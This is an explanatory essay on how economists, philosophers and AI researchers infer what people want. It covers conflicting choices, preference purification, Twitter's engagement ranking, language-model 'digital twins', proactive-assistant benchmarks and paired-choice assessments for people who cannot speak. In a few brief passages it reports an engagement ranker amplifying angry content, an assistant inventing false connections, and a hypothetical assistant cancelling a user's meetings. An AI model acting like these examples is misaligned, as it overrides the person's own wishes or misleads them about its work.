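Consistency does not prove that a preference exists, either. A shopper who always took the stockings on the right would choose consistently whenever the question was repeated with the same layout, even though she had no preference among the stockings themselves. The researchers would have to rearrange the stockings to find this out. More generally, they can change something that should not matter and see whether the answer changes.

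An observer still has to decide which details of a situation should not affect a person's choice. This is easy with identical stockings but harder with Erna, the polite dinner guest who took the apple only when there was also an orange. An observer who assumed the orange was irrelevant would conclude that she did not know whether she wanted an apple.

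## What counts as a person's preference when their choices conflict?

Erna's refusal of the last apple stops looking inconsistent once an observer knows that she is polite. Other conflicts remain however much the observer knows. Suppose Ruth orders lunch from her office canteen a week ahead and asks for fruit. When the day comes, the canteen lets her change her order, and she switches to cake. She does this most weeks, knows what both taste like, and would take either over stale bread. A machine ordering for her would need to work out which she prefers, if she prefers either.

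*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry, than just after lunch. Being hungry today seems a poor reason to want a Mars bar next week, but that does not tell us whether a Mars bar or an apple is the better choice.

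### Trusting only the choices that agree

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes following a person's choices where those choices agree and drawing no conclusion where they conflict. Under its criterion, option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. It treats the timing of a choice, the labels on the options and the default as conditions that may affect what the person chooses but are not part of what they get.

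| On offer | Ruth's choice a week ahead | Ruth's choice on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit, cake or bread | Fruit | Cake |
| Fruit or cake | Fruit | Cake |
| Fruit or bread | Fruit | Fruit |
| Cake or bread | Cake | Cake |

Ruth never takes the bread when she could have fruit or cake, so the bread ranks last. She sometimes chooses cake over fruit and sometimes the reverse, so the criterion leaves those two unranked. That doesn't mean she is indifferent between them. If she were, she would always choose a slightly better cake over the fruit, but she would probably still choose fruit when ordering a week ahead.

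Prices show how much is in doubt. Suppose Ruth would pay the following amounts to swap one dessert for another.

| Swap | A week ahead | On the day | Value of the swap to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread for cake | £1.00 | £2.00 | Between £1.00 and £2.00 |
| Bread for fruit | £1.50 | £1.20 | Between £1.20 and £1.50 |
| Cake for fruit | £0.50 | −£0.80 | Between a loss of 80p and a gain of 50p |

Replacing her bread with cake is worth doing if it costs less than £1, but not if it costs more than £2. Between those figures, we cannot tell from her choices whether it is worth doing.

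Ruth's choices would no longer conflict if "cake chosen on the day" and "cake chosen a week ahead" counted as different options, like Erna's apple and last apple. But her choices would then no longer help anyone who had to choose for her, because "cake chosen by the canteen" would be a new option that she has never taken or refused.

In 2016 Bernheim gave a further argument for the criterion by proving that only its ranking meets three conditions. The ranking must not run in a circle, it must put x above y if the person never takes y when x is available, and it must not imply that any choice the observer has decided to trust was a mistake. In Ruth's case, bread must go below the other two desserts because she never takes it when she could have either of them. Ranking fruit above cake would make her choice on the day a mistake, and ranking cake above fruit would make her advance order a mistake,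 so the only ranking that meets all three conditions puts bread last and leaves fruit and cake unranked against each other.

The criterion can give clear answers even when people's choices conflict. Infante and colleagues called it "rather unhelpful", but Sugden later conceded in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* that this description was unfair. As an example, Bernheim describes a study he did with Fradkin and Popov of American pension plans, in which many workers keep whatever contribution rate their employer sets as the default. These workers act as if changing the rate were extremely burdensome, and economists disagree about whether that burden is real. The disagreement made little difference to which default was best, because only workers who change the rate bear the burden, and they tend to be the ones for whom it is small.

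### Which choices are mistakes?

Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to discard some choices before applying the criterion. The usual way of deciding which choices to discard is circular, because it identifies mistakes by their conflict with a person's true preferences, and identifies those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes.

Bernheim proposes resolving the conflict by looking at what the person understood. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box over a red one because she remembers it as containing bananas, but it contains pears, and the red box contains apples. Her choice counts as a mistake if she misunderstood her options, given the information she had, and would have chosen differently without the misunderstanding. Misunderstanding alone is not enough, since Norma might prefer pears to apples and pick the yellow box anyway. An American who looks left and steps in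 front of a London bus meets both conditions, because he thought the road was clear and does not step out when he has seen the traffic.

This standard is stricter than Armstrong's suggestion that machines treat regret as evidence of a mistake, because it requires more than regret. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had picked apples, she may just feel differently now. She has identified an error if she says she had forgotten about the pears.

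Ruth's choices mostly pass this test. The observer can discard a choice if she took the cake because she misread a label and would otherwise have taken fruit, but she usually knows what she is getting. Bernheim argues that behavioural research has shown people to be wrong only about how to get what they want, never about what they want for its own sake. Someone who thinks Ruth enjoys cake too much disagrees with her about how to live, which doesn't show that her choice was a mistake.

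Bernheim also refuses to attribute preferences to people that nothing they do could reveal. Suppose an economist claims that a man who never orders salad really prefers it but is the victim of habit. If no setting would break the habit, Bernheim thinks the supposed preference is probably invented. This rule would exclude some of the stranger explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann considered, such as that a man who eats cake every night hates it. However, the rule is a normative assumption too, and if someone makes the same mistake in every situation an observer can find or arrange, the observer will have to accept the mistake as the person's preference.

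The test is also harder to apply when people misunderstand a principle rather than a fact. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi offered people pairs of equivalent investments. For example, one might pay $24 in 15 days, and the other $10 plus interest compounded at 6% a day over the same period, which comes to almost $24. If someone valued the two differently and did badly on a test of compound interest, the researchers trusted their valuation of the plain $24 and discarded the other. By this measure, a course on compound interest taught people a good deal but did not improve their decisions overall, because their choices depended on the course's motivational rhetoric rather than its content.

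Sugden accepts that the method may work for Norma's boxes but objects to this use of it. He argues that a final sum and a rate of return are two descriptions of the same investment, and that neither is more correct. People untrained in finance probably don't work out a cash flow and then discount it, so their choices may not come from a mistake in that calculation. The researchers still seem right to prefer the final sum, because it tells people how much money they will have to spend. But Sugden's objection is a reason for designers to be cautious about discarding a person's choices because she failed a test.

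### Is there a hidden preference to recover?

Many behavioural economists assume that people like Ruth have a consistent ranking, and that errors hide it. Infante and colleagues call the attempt to recover it "preference purification", a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better decisions, take this ranking to be the one people would act on if they paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

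Bleichrodt and colleagues devised a version for doctors. Suppose a patient gave contradictory answers to survey questions about risky treatments and is now unconscious. The doctor fits her answers with a model that allows for two common distortions, giving probabilities the wrong weight and minding losses more than equal gains. The doctor then removes the distortions and uses the corrected model to choose her treatment.

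An economist would probably conclude that Ruth prefers fruit, treating the extra pull of immediate pleasure as a distortion, like the hyperbolic discounting that led Alice into the donut shop. Bernheim points out that the same model supports the opposite reading, in which people appreciate pleasure properly only in the moment and over-intellectualise when they plan. He notes that few people on their deathbeds wish they had spent more time at the office, and wonders whether economists who favour the long view are just successful workaholics who think everyone else should be more like them.

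We may be unable to tell from Ruth's choices which reading is right. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) describes a man who always shares a prize equally because he would feel guilty if he kept it. He might be happier if someone else gave him all the money, since he would then have nothing to feel guilty about. But no choice of his can reveal this, because if he chose to let someone else impose the unequal split, he would be responsible for the result and would still feel guilty. Similarly, Ruth may order fruit to avoid guilt but be happiest when a colleague hands her cake.

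Infante and colleagues make the more basic objection that there may be nothing to recover. They argue that purification assumes each person has an "inner rational agent" trapped in a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. They describe an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues in which students choosing between a coffee mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12, while students who already had the mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up. The gap looks irrational, but it does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

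They then imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, memory, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake. He may still be unable to say which is better overall, unless some rule sets how to weigh health against enjoyment. If he then takes whichever is displayed more prominently, he has made no error. He could adopt an arbitrary preference to be consistent, but Joe would hardly have had that preference all along.

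Infante and colleagues still accept purification for people who buy the same electricity on a needlessly expensive tariff, because paying less for the same thing is better on almost any view. Purification is much less convincing when people have to weigh one good thing against another, as Ruth does.

One reply is that purification does not need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. It argues that we can define purified preferences by structural rationality, as a standard for judging a person's attitudes rather than a description of something inside the person. This would answer the complaint about psychology, but more than one consistent ranking might fit Ruth's attitudes equally well.

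Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that defenders of hidden preferences face a dilemma. If these preferences are real mental states, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are only what a person would prefer in other circumstances, they may be a poor guide to what she wants now. Thoma proposes starting from what a person fundamentally cares about now and correcting only her reasoning. She thinks Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, as Bernheim later interpreted it, is an acceptable way to do this because it can leave options unranked.

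Sugden answers that what people fundamentally care about may vary with context as much as their choices do. A week ahead, Ruth may sincerely think health matters most, and on the day she may just as sincerely think life is short. If so, she would still reach different conclusions at the two times even after her reasoning was corrected.

### Giving people more options instead

Sugden's alternative avoids ranking fruit and cake. His opportunity criterion, first set out in *The Opportunity Criterion* (Sugden, 2004), counts a person as better off when she can choose everything she could before and something more. By this standard, a canteen that adds fruit to a menu of cake and bread makes Ruth better off, whichever she picks and however often she changes her mind.

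Sugden compares this to choosing a pension at 30. Someone that age may not know whether she will want to spend the money on a cruise, on care or on a home for stray dogs, but she can already see that a larger pension is better. He also showed that a market can satisfy the criterion even when its consumers have incoherent preferences, if rational traders compete to profit from dealing with them.

This is useful advice for someone designing a menu, but less useful for a machine that has to choose one dessert. The criterion compares two menus only if one contains everything on the other, so it cannot rank fruit and bread against cake and bread. Ruth might also want fewer options. If she asks the canteen to refuse any change to her order, she is trying to keep to her plan because she expects to want something else on Thursday. Christian Schubert similarly objected that people may reasonably restrict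 their future opportunities in order to develop. Sugden, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, replies that his account leaves room for self-development and that such wishes are less common than Schubert suggests. That may be true of shoppers in general, but a machine serving one person would need to determine whether she is an exception.

### What would she want if she knew more?

Philosophers who explain a person's good by her desires usually restrict which desires count. Informed-desire theories count what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. Richard Brandt's test was whether a desire would survive repeated and vivid reflection on the relevant information. For example, Ruth might choose the canteen's cake over its fruit for the sake of her health if she knew that the fruit comes in syrup and has more sugar.

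However, information can change people in ways that make their informed wishes irrelevant to who they are now. Thoma imagines that if she knew everything publicly available, she would no longer want to read or learn. That would be no reason to stop reading today. Peter Railton's version of the theory avoids this by asking what the informed person would want for herself as she actually is. An informed Thoma could see that the real one still has plenty to learn. But if learning so much had also changed what she cares about, her advice might suit the real Thoma no better than a stranger's would.

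Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed a far more ambitious idealisation as a goal for an extremely advanced AI. His *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* now describes an AI that would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it did, and understood and controlled themselves better. It would act on these idealised wishes only to the extent that most people's idealised wishes agreed. An earlier wording, quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, adds the condition that we "were more the people we wished we were".

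Resolving Ruth's conflict under these conditions still requires a judgement about which of her wishes should control her choice. Giving her more self-control would lead her to choose fruit only if that wish is her advance order. If she has always wished she were more spontaneous, making her more like the person she wants to be might lead her to choose cake. A participant in the forum discussion *CEV* objects that people's ideals differ more than their everyday wants do, so the further a machine extrapolates, the harder it will be to find agreement. The participant would first look for agreement among people as they are, and only then extrapolate.

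In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong also proposed a method that stays closer to the person as she is. A machine would collect her partial preferences, which are the limited comparisons people make when they imagine one thing changing and everything else staying much the same. Ruth might imagine the taste of the cake and prefer it, then imagine an afternoon without a sugar crash and prefer the fruit. The machine would also collect her preferences about her preferences, such as a wish to care less about cake, and use them to adjust the weight of the others. It would then combine everything into a single reward function.

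Suppose the taste counts 5 in favour of cake and the afternoon counts 4 in favour of fruit. If Ruth's wish to care less about cake reduces the weight of its taste by a third, to about 3.3, fruit wins. If it reduces the weight by only a tenth, to 4.5, cake still wins. Someone has to decide how much such a wish should count, and Ruth may never have thought about it. The result would at least be based on things she does think, so it is less likely than the verdict of someone who knows everything to sound like a stranger's wishes.

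### Reasons, values and roles

Yudkowsky and Armstrong still look for something that a machine can satisfy or maximise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this treats preferences as too basic. They argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, so a machine should model the values as well. In their account, a person evaluates the options by separate standards such as health, pleasure and thrift, weighs these against one another as far as she can, and then acts. Ruth may have the same standards on both days and only weigh them differently. A machine that modelled this could predict that she would be pleased by a dessert that was both healthy and delicious, which a record of "fruit, then cake" alone would not reveal.

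Sometimes a person cannot rank their options, even after weighing them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one with material security and no political freedom. A single reward function has to rank one option above the other or give them equal value, though the person may do neither. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not object to reward functions in narrower settings, such as buying groceries, where people usually know how they want to trade quality against cost.

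They conclude that a machine should aim to meet the standards of its role rather than satisfy preferences. They argue that much AI training already works this way, because people who compare a language model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not which one they would most like to read. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the standard of a good human assistant, who does not assume that a wish expressed in one setting applies in another. When a choice is hard, such an assistant helps the person understand it and does not pretend to know which option is best. The assistant also puts the person's lasting values ahead of a passing request where that seems right, allows those values to change, and refuses to help harm others.

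On Thursday, such an assistant might remind Ruth that she ordered fruit, ask whether she still wants it, and bring what she says. A dietitian's app that she had signed up for to lose weight could reasonably push harder. Under this standard, then, the same conflict could call for different responses from different machines. But it leaves open who should set the standards, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to decide collectively. It also helps least when the assistant cannot ask Ruth what she wants, because the assistant still has to bring her something.

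### When people stop wanting what they lack

A person's choices can also agree with one another only because their preferences have shrunk to fit what is available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster called such preferences "adaptive" and discussed the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. He distinguished this unnoticed process from deliberately learning to be content with what one has.

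Suppose the canteen had served no fruit for ten years, and Ruth had come to think of it as food for other people. When fruit returned to the menu, she would take cake every time. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would unambiguously rank cake above fruit. There would be no inconsistency for purification to remove, and learning more facts might not change her choice, since she could know everything about fruit and still not want it.

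The economist Amartya Sen argued that severely deprived people with little hope of a better life often adjust their desires to what seems possible, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of how well they are doing. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a village in southern India who had no reliable supply of clean water and who apparently felt no anger about it before a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. A machine that inferred these women's wants from their choices or complaints would have concluded that clean water was not a priority.

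Critics can object that correcting such preferences is paternalistic, because someone has to decide whether a person's contentment is a symptom of deprivation or a considered view. People in restrictive circumstances often understand them very well and are making the best bargain they can, as the philosopher Uma Narayan argued about women who follow customs they partly resent. Bernheim's principles would also protect a settled preference of this kind if the person understands her options.

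Nussbaum tried to limit the paternalism by arguing that governments should secure people's ability to be healthy, educated and politically active, and leave them to decide whether to use it. For example, someone with enough food may still choose to fast. Like Sugden's criterion, her approach offers options rather than imposing outcomes, but Nussbaum has to judge which options matter most, which Sugden tries to avoid doing for anyone.

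Offering people new options can also provide evidence. If Ruth tries the fruit for a few weeks and starts to choose it, her earlier lack of interest probably reflected what the canteen used to serve. A sceptic could still say that the new menu created her taste for fruit rather than let her act on one she already had, just as they could say that the village programme taught the women to be angry.

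## How well do deployed systems infer wants that people have not stated?

People rarely tell a video or social media service what they want, so most services infer it from their behaviour. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that this treats engagement as a revealed preference. A user who lingers on an angry tweet is likely to get more like it, whether she lingered out of interest or dismay.

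### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a service to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl. The host could refill a bowl of salad more confidently.

In their model, a user has an impulsive part and a reflective part. After each video, the impulsive part may make her watch the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective part decides whether she stays. The reflective part enjoys the videos until it has had enough, and after that each one only takes up her time. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place, knowing how hard she will find it to stop.

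Let v be the value of each video to her while she is still interested, and W the value of whatever else she could do with the time. Let q be the chance that she is still interested after each video, and p the chance that a video pulls her straight into the next. Then, on average,

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

satisfaction = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, so each video leaves her 1 better off while she is interested and 1 worse off once she loses interest. q is 0.9 in the first three rows below.

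| Feed | Videos while interested | Videos afterwards | Total watched | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tempting (p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Tempting (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Very tempting (p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Not tempting, but interesting for longer | 19 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

A service that records only how much she watches cannot distinguish the last two feeds. If it keeps making the very tempting feed more tempting, her viewing will rise a little further, and she will look like one of its keenest users until she stops watching completely. With p at 0.92, opening the app would leave her worse off on average, so she stays away.

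The service in this model is designed only to make the viewer happy. It has no advertisements to sell and no incentive to change her preferences, but it still fails her because it misinterprets her behaviour. Temptation is not always bad for her, because if the more tempting videos are also better, her satisfaction can rise with her viewing for a while before it falls.

Kleinberg and his co-authors treat the reflective part's wishes as what the user really wants. That is a normative assumption, open to Bernheim's objection that people can over-intellectualise when they plan. But in the model, any conflict between the two parts is enough to make viewing time ambiguous, and people who delete an app they use every day plainly have such a conflict.

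### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli and her co-authors studied how engagement differs from stated wants among Twitter users. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. For comparison, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two lists mixed in random order.

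The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| What participants judged | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Their own feelings about the other political side after reading | −0.17 |
| Whether they wanted to see such tweets: all tweets | +0.06 |
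| Whether they wanted to see such tweets: political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. But users rated the tweets it chose only slightly better than those in a date-ordered list, and rated its political tweets worse. The comparison also suggests that the extra anger did not come only from the accounts people had chosen to follow.

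The researchers then simulated a different ranking by selecting the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from their pool of about 20. This selection was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore mean they hear less from people they disagree with.

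When a user liked several tweets equally, the researchers put the less hostile ones first. This small change seemed to help, greatly reducing hostility without adding more tweets from the user's own side. Either ranking might work differently on a whole platform, because the algorithm had already chosen about half of each pool. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study captured their feeds only at single moments. The study shows which tweets the ranking selected, but it does not show whether the ranking changed anyone's politics.

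### Predicting what people will say

Language models can draw on much richer evidence than clicks, including interviews, emails and pictures of a person's screen. Researchers usually test how well the models predict people, but these tests can measure different things. A model might correctly estimate that 60% of a town supports a new swimming pool without being able to predict how any one resident would vote. It might also predict that someone will eat a slice of cake without identifying whether they want to.

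A 2024 study of about 1,000 Americans reported that a language model predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as they themselves repeated them two weeks later. The November 2026 revision, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), uses a more recent model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 people for about two hours, following a script that ranged from their life stories to views on current issues. The model then predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study.

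| Basis of the prediction | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these simulations closed about two-thirds of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and matching the person's own consistency. Dividing the simulation's score by the person's own consistency score, as the 85% figure does, gives a more flattering 92%, but always guessing the most common answer would score 75% on that scale.

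Most of the benefit did not depend on a long interview. When the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript at random, the interview-based model still matched 67.1% of answers. They estimate that the interviews contain explicit answers to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring answers to about four in ten.

The same people also played five games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share. The interviews and surveys did not help predict their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fully informed model's average error was 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone and 0.21 for the person's own choices on retest. The model tended to predict choices that would earn more money than people's real ones did. Liu, Geng and colleagues had found a similar tendency to overestimate people's rationality. People's statements about themselves seem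 to predict their other statements better than they predict choices that cost them money.

### New questions and group averages

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported less encouraging results from a test with more varied questions. The researchers built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions. An earlier test of the same twins had reported 72% accuracy, or 88% of the participants' consistency in their own answers, but had not compared the twins with simpler predictions. Peng's team invited the participants back for 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

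Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer came to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
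| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers hardly improved accuracy over 14 demographic facts, but they did improve correlation. For example, two similar people might rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins given only their demographics might both answer 3. Twins given the 500 answers might answer 3 and 5, which are still both wrong by 1 but put the two people in the right order. This would help a researcher who wants to know which of them feels less in control, but it would not make an assistant's estimate of how either person feels more accurate.

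The twins were also mediocre at predicting averages. Their average answers differed from the participants' by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from estimating the average using only ten real people. The twins' answers also varied less than the participants' and were more favourable to technology. For example, the twins were more willing to accept algorithms in hiring.

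Park's results probably look better than Peng's partly because of the questions. Park and his co-authors removed questions that duplicated the interview, but many of the rest were on familiar subjects such as religion, family and politics, while Peng's studies often put people in unfamiliar situations. A system meant to anticipate someone's needs will face both familiar subjects and unfamiliar situations. Newer models do not fully explain the difference. Most of Peng's work used GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not improve on it.

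Peng's digital twins were also more accurate for richer and better-educated people. In Park's study, adding survey answers and interviews narrowed these gaps. Anyone hoping to use such predictions for patients who cannot speak for themselves would need to check how accurate they are for the patients least like the average participant.

### Predicting the next action

Predicting what someone will do next is harder than predicting a survey answer, because there are thousands of possible actions. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) used a month of phone activity from 20 people, about 360,000 actions in all. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues trained a model to search each person's history for similar moments and predict their next few actions. Another language model scored how closely the predictions matched what the person did.

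About 17% of the predictions scored at least half marks, as did 26% of those the model was most confident in. The average score was 39% higher than that of the best model given only instructions and examples. The study did not measure how well people can predict themselves, so these figures don't show how much better a model could do.

Correctly predicting what a person will do does not show what they want, as with the daily smoker. In one of the study's examples, someone snoozes her alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02, and the model predicts that she will snooze it again. To help her, an assistant would need to infer whether she would be glad of the extra sleep or angry about missing her train.

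Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, came closer to testing this by asking people whether a system's statements about them were correct. The system observes a person's computer activity, writes statements about that person and gives each one a confidence score. In one test, 18 people gave it their last 200 emails. They judged 76% of a sample of its statements to be correct, including one that someone was annoyed by notifications from a particular website. All the statements with the highest confidence score were correct.

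That is a better test of wants than predicting a click, since the person can say whether the system is right. But the study compared the system only with simpler versions of itself, which were about as accurate, so we don't know how many of the statements would have been true of almost anyone. People sometimes sincerely defend choices they never made, so they may also accept a plausible description of themselves even if it is wrong. The system made some clear mistakes, such as treating a phishing email as evidence of the recipient's interests.

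Five people then let an assistant based on the system watch their screens for five days and offer help. They rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. For one participant, the assistant planned a house move, working backwards from the moving date and accounting for the budget and a roommate. About a fifth of the suggestions had roughly the right idea, but the assistant failed to carry them out.

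One of those failures was useful anyway. The assistant outlined a podcast that a participant had been meaning to hear and claimed that it connected with the participant's work. The connections were "total garbage", but they prompted the participant to listen to the podcast and then work for hours. The study shows that an assistant can sometimes find help that people value but would not have requested. We can't estimate from it how often this happens, because all five participants knew the researchers or knew someone who did.

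The researchers also ask which of a person's wants such a system should serve. A system that accurately models someone who prefers ice cream to work might cancel her meetings to give her more time to eat it. Ruth's case raises the same problem, but here the assistant can act before the person orders anything.

### Needs that nobody has mentioned

Several tests from 2026 directly measure whether assistants can infer what people have not said. The broadest, *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), covers 42 people who logged their meals, work, shopping and other activities for 28 to 44 days. Each person also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The researchers then gave 54 language models different amounts of information and asked them to predict the answers.

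| What the models knew | Average of 54 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| The full log | 47.2% | 55.0% |
| The log, a profile and a vague summary of the person's survey answers | – | 73.2% |

With no information about the person, the models averaged 34.8%. The full log added about 12 percentage points, and a written profile added only 3.5 more. This supports the idea that behaviour contains information that people leave out when they describe themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 73.2%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70.0%. Newer models usually scored higher.

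However, language models wrote about half of the events in the logs to fill gaps, and some of these events were designed to reflect preferences from the participants' survey answers. When the researchers removed the invented events, four representative models lost between 2 and 11 points on the full log. The 55.0% therefore probably overestimates what a model could learn from these people's real entries.

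The test also treats each person's answers as correct, without asking the questions twice. Park's participants matched their own earlier answers only about 80% of the time on a different survey, so no model is likely to reach 100% on this test. Some of the best models' errors may be on questions where the person had no settled preference.

An assistant also has to infer when a person wants help. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, none of them among the most recent, on 254 moments from 15 people's logs. The people had said they would welcome help at 111 of these moments. Each model's score combined the share of those 111 moments it found with the share of its offers that were wanted. Working from written logs, the models scored between 54% and 70%. Offering help every time would have scored 61%, better than four of the ten. Even the best of these models gave a reason that matched the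 person's own less than 40% of the time.

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on needs that users imply in conversation. In one example, a user has finished preparing for an event and says she will load her car after work the next day. Wishing her a safe drive is polite but adds nothing. A more useful reply suggests loading the car in reverse order, so that the things she needs first come out first.

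The best model passed 73% of the tests that needed an inference from one detail early in a conversation. Once the user had signalled that the task was finished, GPT-5.5 did best with a pass rate of 37%, and 14 of the 16 models scored below 20%. The gap may partly reflect how developers have trained models to end a conversation, since models that did equally well on standard tests differed widely here. These were the leading models of spring 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones.

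A language model simulated the users in these conversations, and another model wrote the standard for each reply before seeing the reply. A pass therefore means that the reply met a need that the test's designers had built in. Harfi and colleagues also asked human raters to compare a model's usual replies with those it wrote when it could see the standard for the end of the conversation. The raters preferred the latter in 80% of the comparisons that were not ties. This is good evidence that people find such help appealing, although the raters did not have the needs themselves.

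Some unstated requirements are exceptions to what a person asks for. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of someone at a medical appointment who asks an assistant to turn on "Do Not Disturb" but may still want calls from emergency contacts to get through. Following the instruction literally could leave the person unreachable in an emergency.

A system can also infer a preference correctly and still be wrong to apply it to a particular request. For example, a man who has asked for a joke in every email probably does not want one in a letter of condolence. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) describes a test in which a model is given a user's earlier conversations and must either apply the preferences they reveal to a new request or set them aside.

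## How are preferences inferred for people who cannot speak for themselves?

Many people with profound intellectual disabilities, advanced dementia or severe brain injuries cannot correct mistakes made on their behalf. Other people decide what they eat, how they spend the day and sometimes whether they stay on life support. If a person has never been able to speak, the main evidence of what she wants is her current behaviour. If she has lost the capacity to decide, there may also be a record of what she said and did before.

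### Choosing between two things

In 1985 Pace and colleagues tested the preferences of people with profound intellectual disabilities by showing them one item at a time and recording whether they approached it. This method works poorly for people who approach nearly everything. In *A Comparison of Two Approaches for Identifying Reinforcers* (1992), Wayne Fisher and colleagues offered two items at once. A reinforcer is anything that makes a person more likely to repeat the behaviour that produced it.

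Fisher, Piazza and colleagues (1996) describe the paired-choice procedure in *Integrating Caregiver Report With a Systematic Choice Assessment to Enhance Reinforcer Identification*. A therapist places two items 70 cm in front of the person and 70 cm apart. If she reaches for one, points at it, or turns or looks towards it within five seconds, she gets it for five seconds and the therapist removes the other. The therapist stops her from taking both. If she does nothing, the therapist lets her try each item, offers the pair once more and then moves on. The standard set has 16 items, including juice, a mirror, a fan, coffee grounds to smell and a hug. The therapist pairs each item with every other once, which makes 120 pairs and takes about an hour.

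Suppose a boy called Sam takes this test with only four items.

| Item | Approached when shown alone | Chosen when paired with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Juice | Every time | 3 times out of 3 |
| Music | Every time | 2 times out of 3 |
| Fan | Every time | 1 time out of 3 |
| Mirror | Every time | 0 times out of 3 |

The items all look equally popular when shown one at a time, but showing them in pairs ranks them. The ranking is only relative, so juice could rank first among things Sam hardly cares about. The Kennedy Krieger Institute's *Paired Stimulus (PS) Preference Assessment Session Description* therefore advises therapists to include items that carers think the person likes. It counts an item as highly preferred if the person approaches and uses it on more than 80% of its trials. Sam might also favour items on one side, as Nisbett and Wilson's stocking shoppers did. Thiessen (2009),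 in *Evaluation of Mixed Multiple- and Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessments with Adults*, dealt with this by presenting each pair twice and swapping the items' sides the second time.

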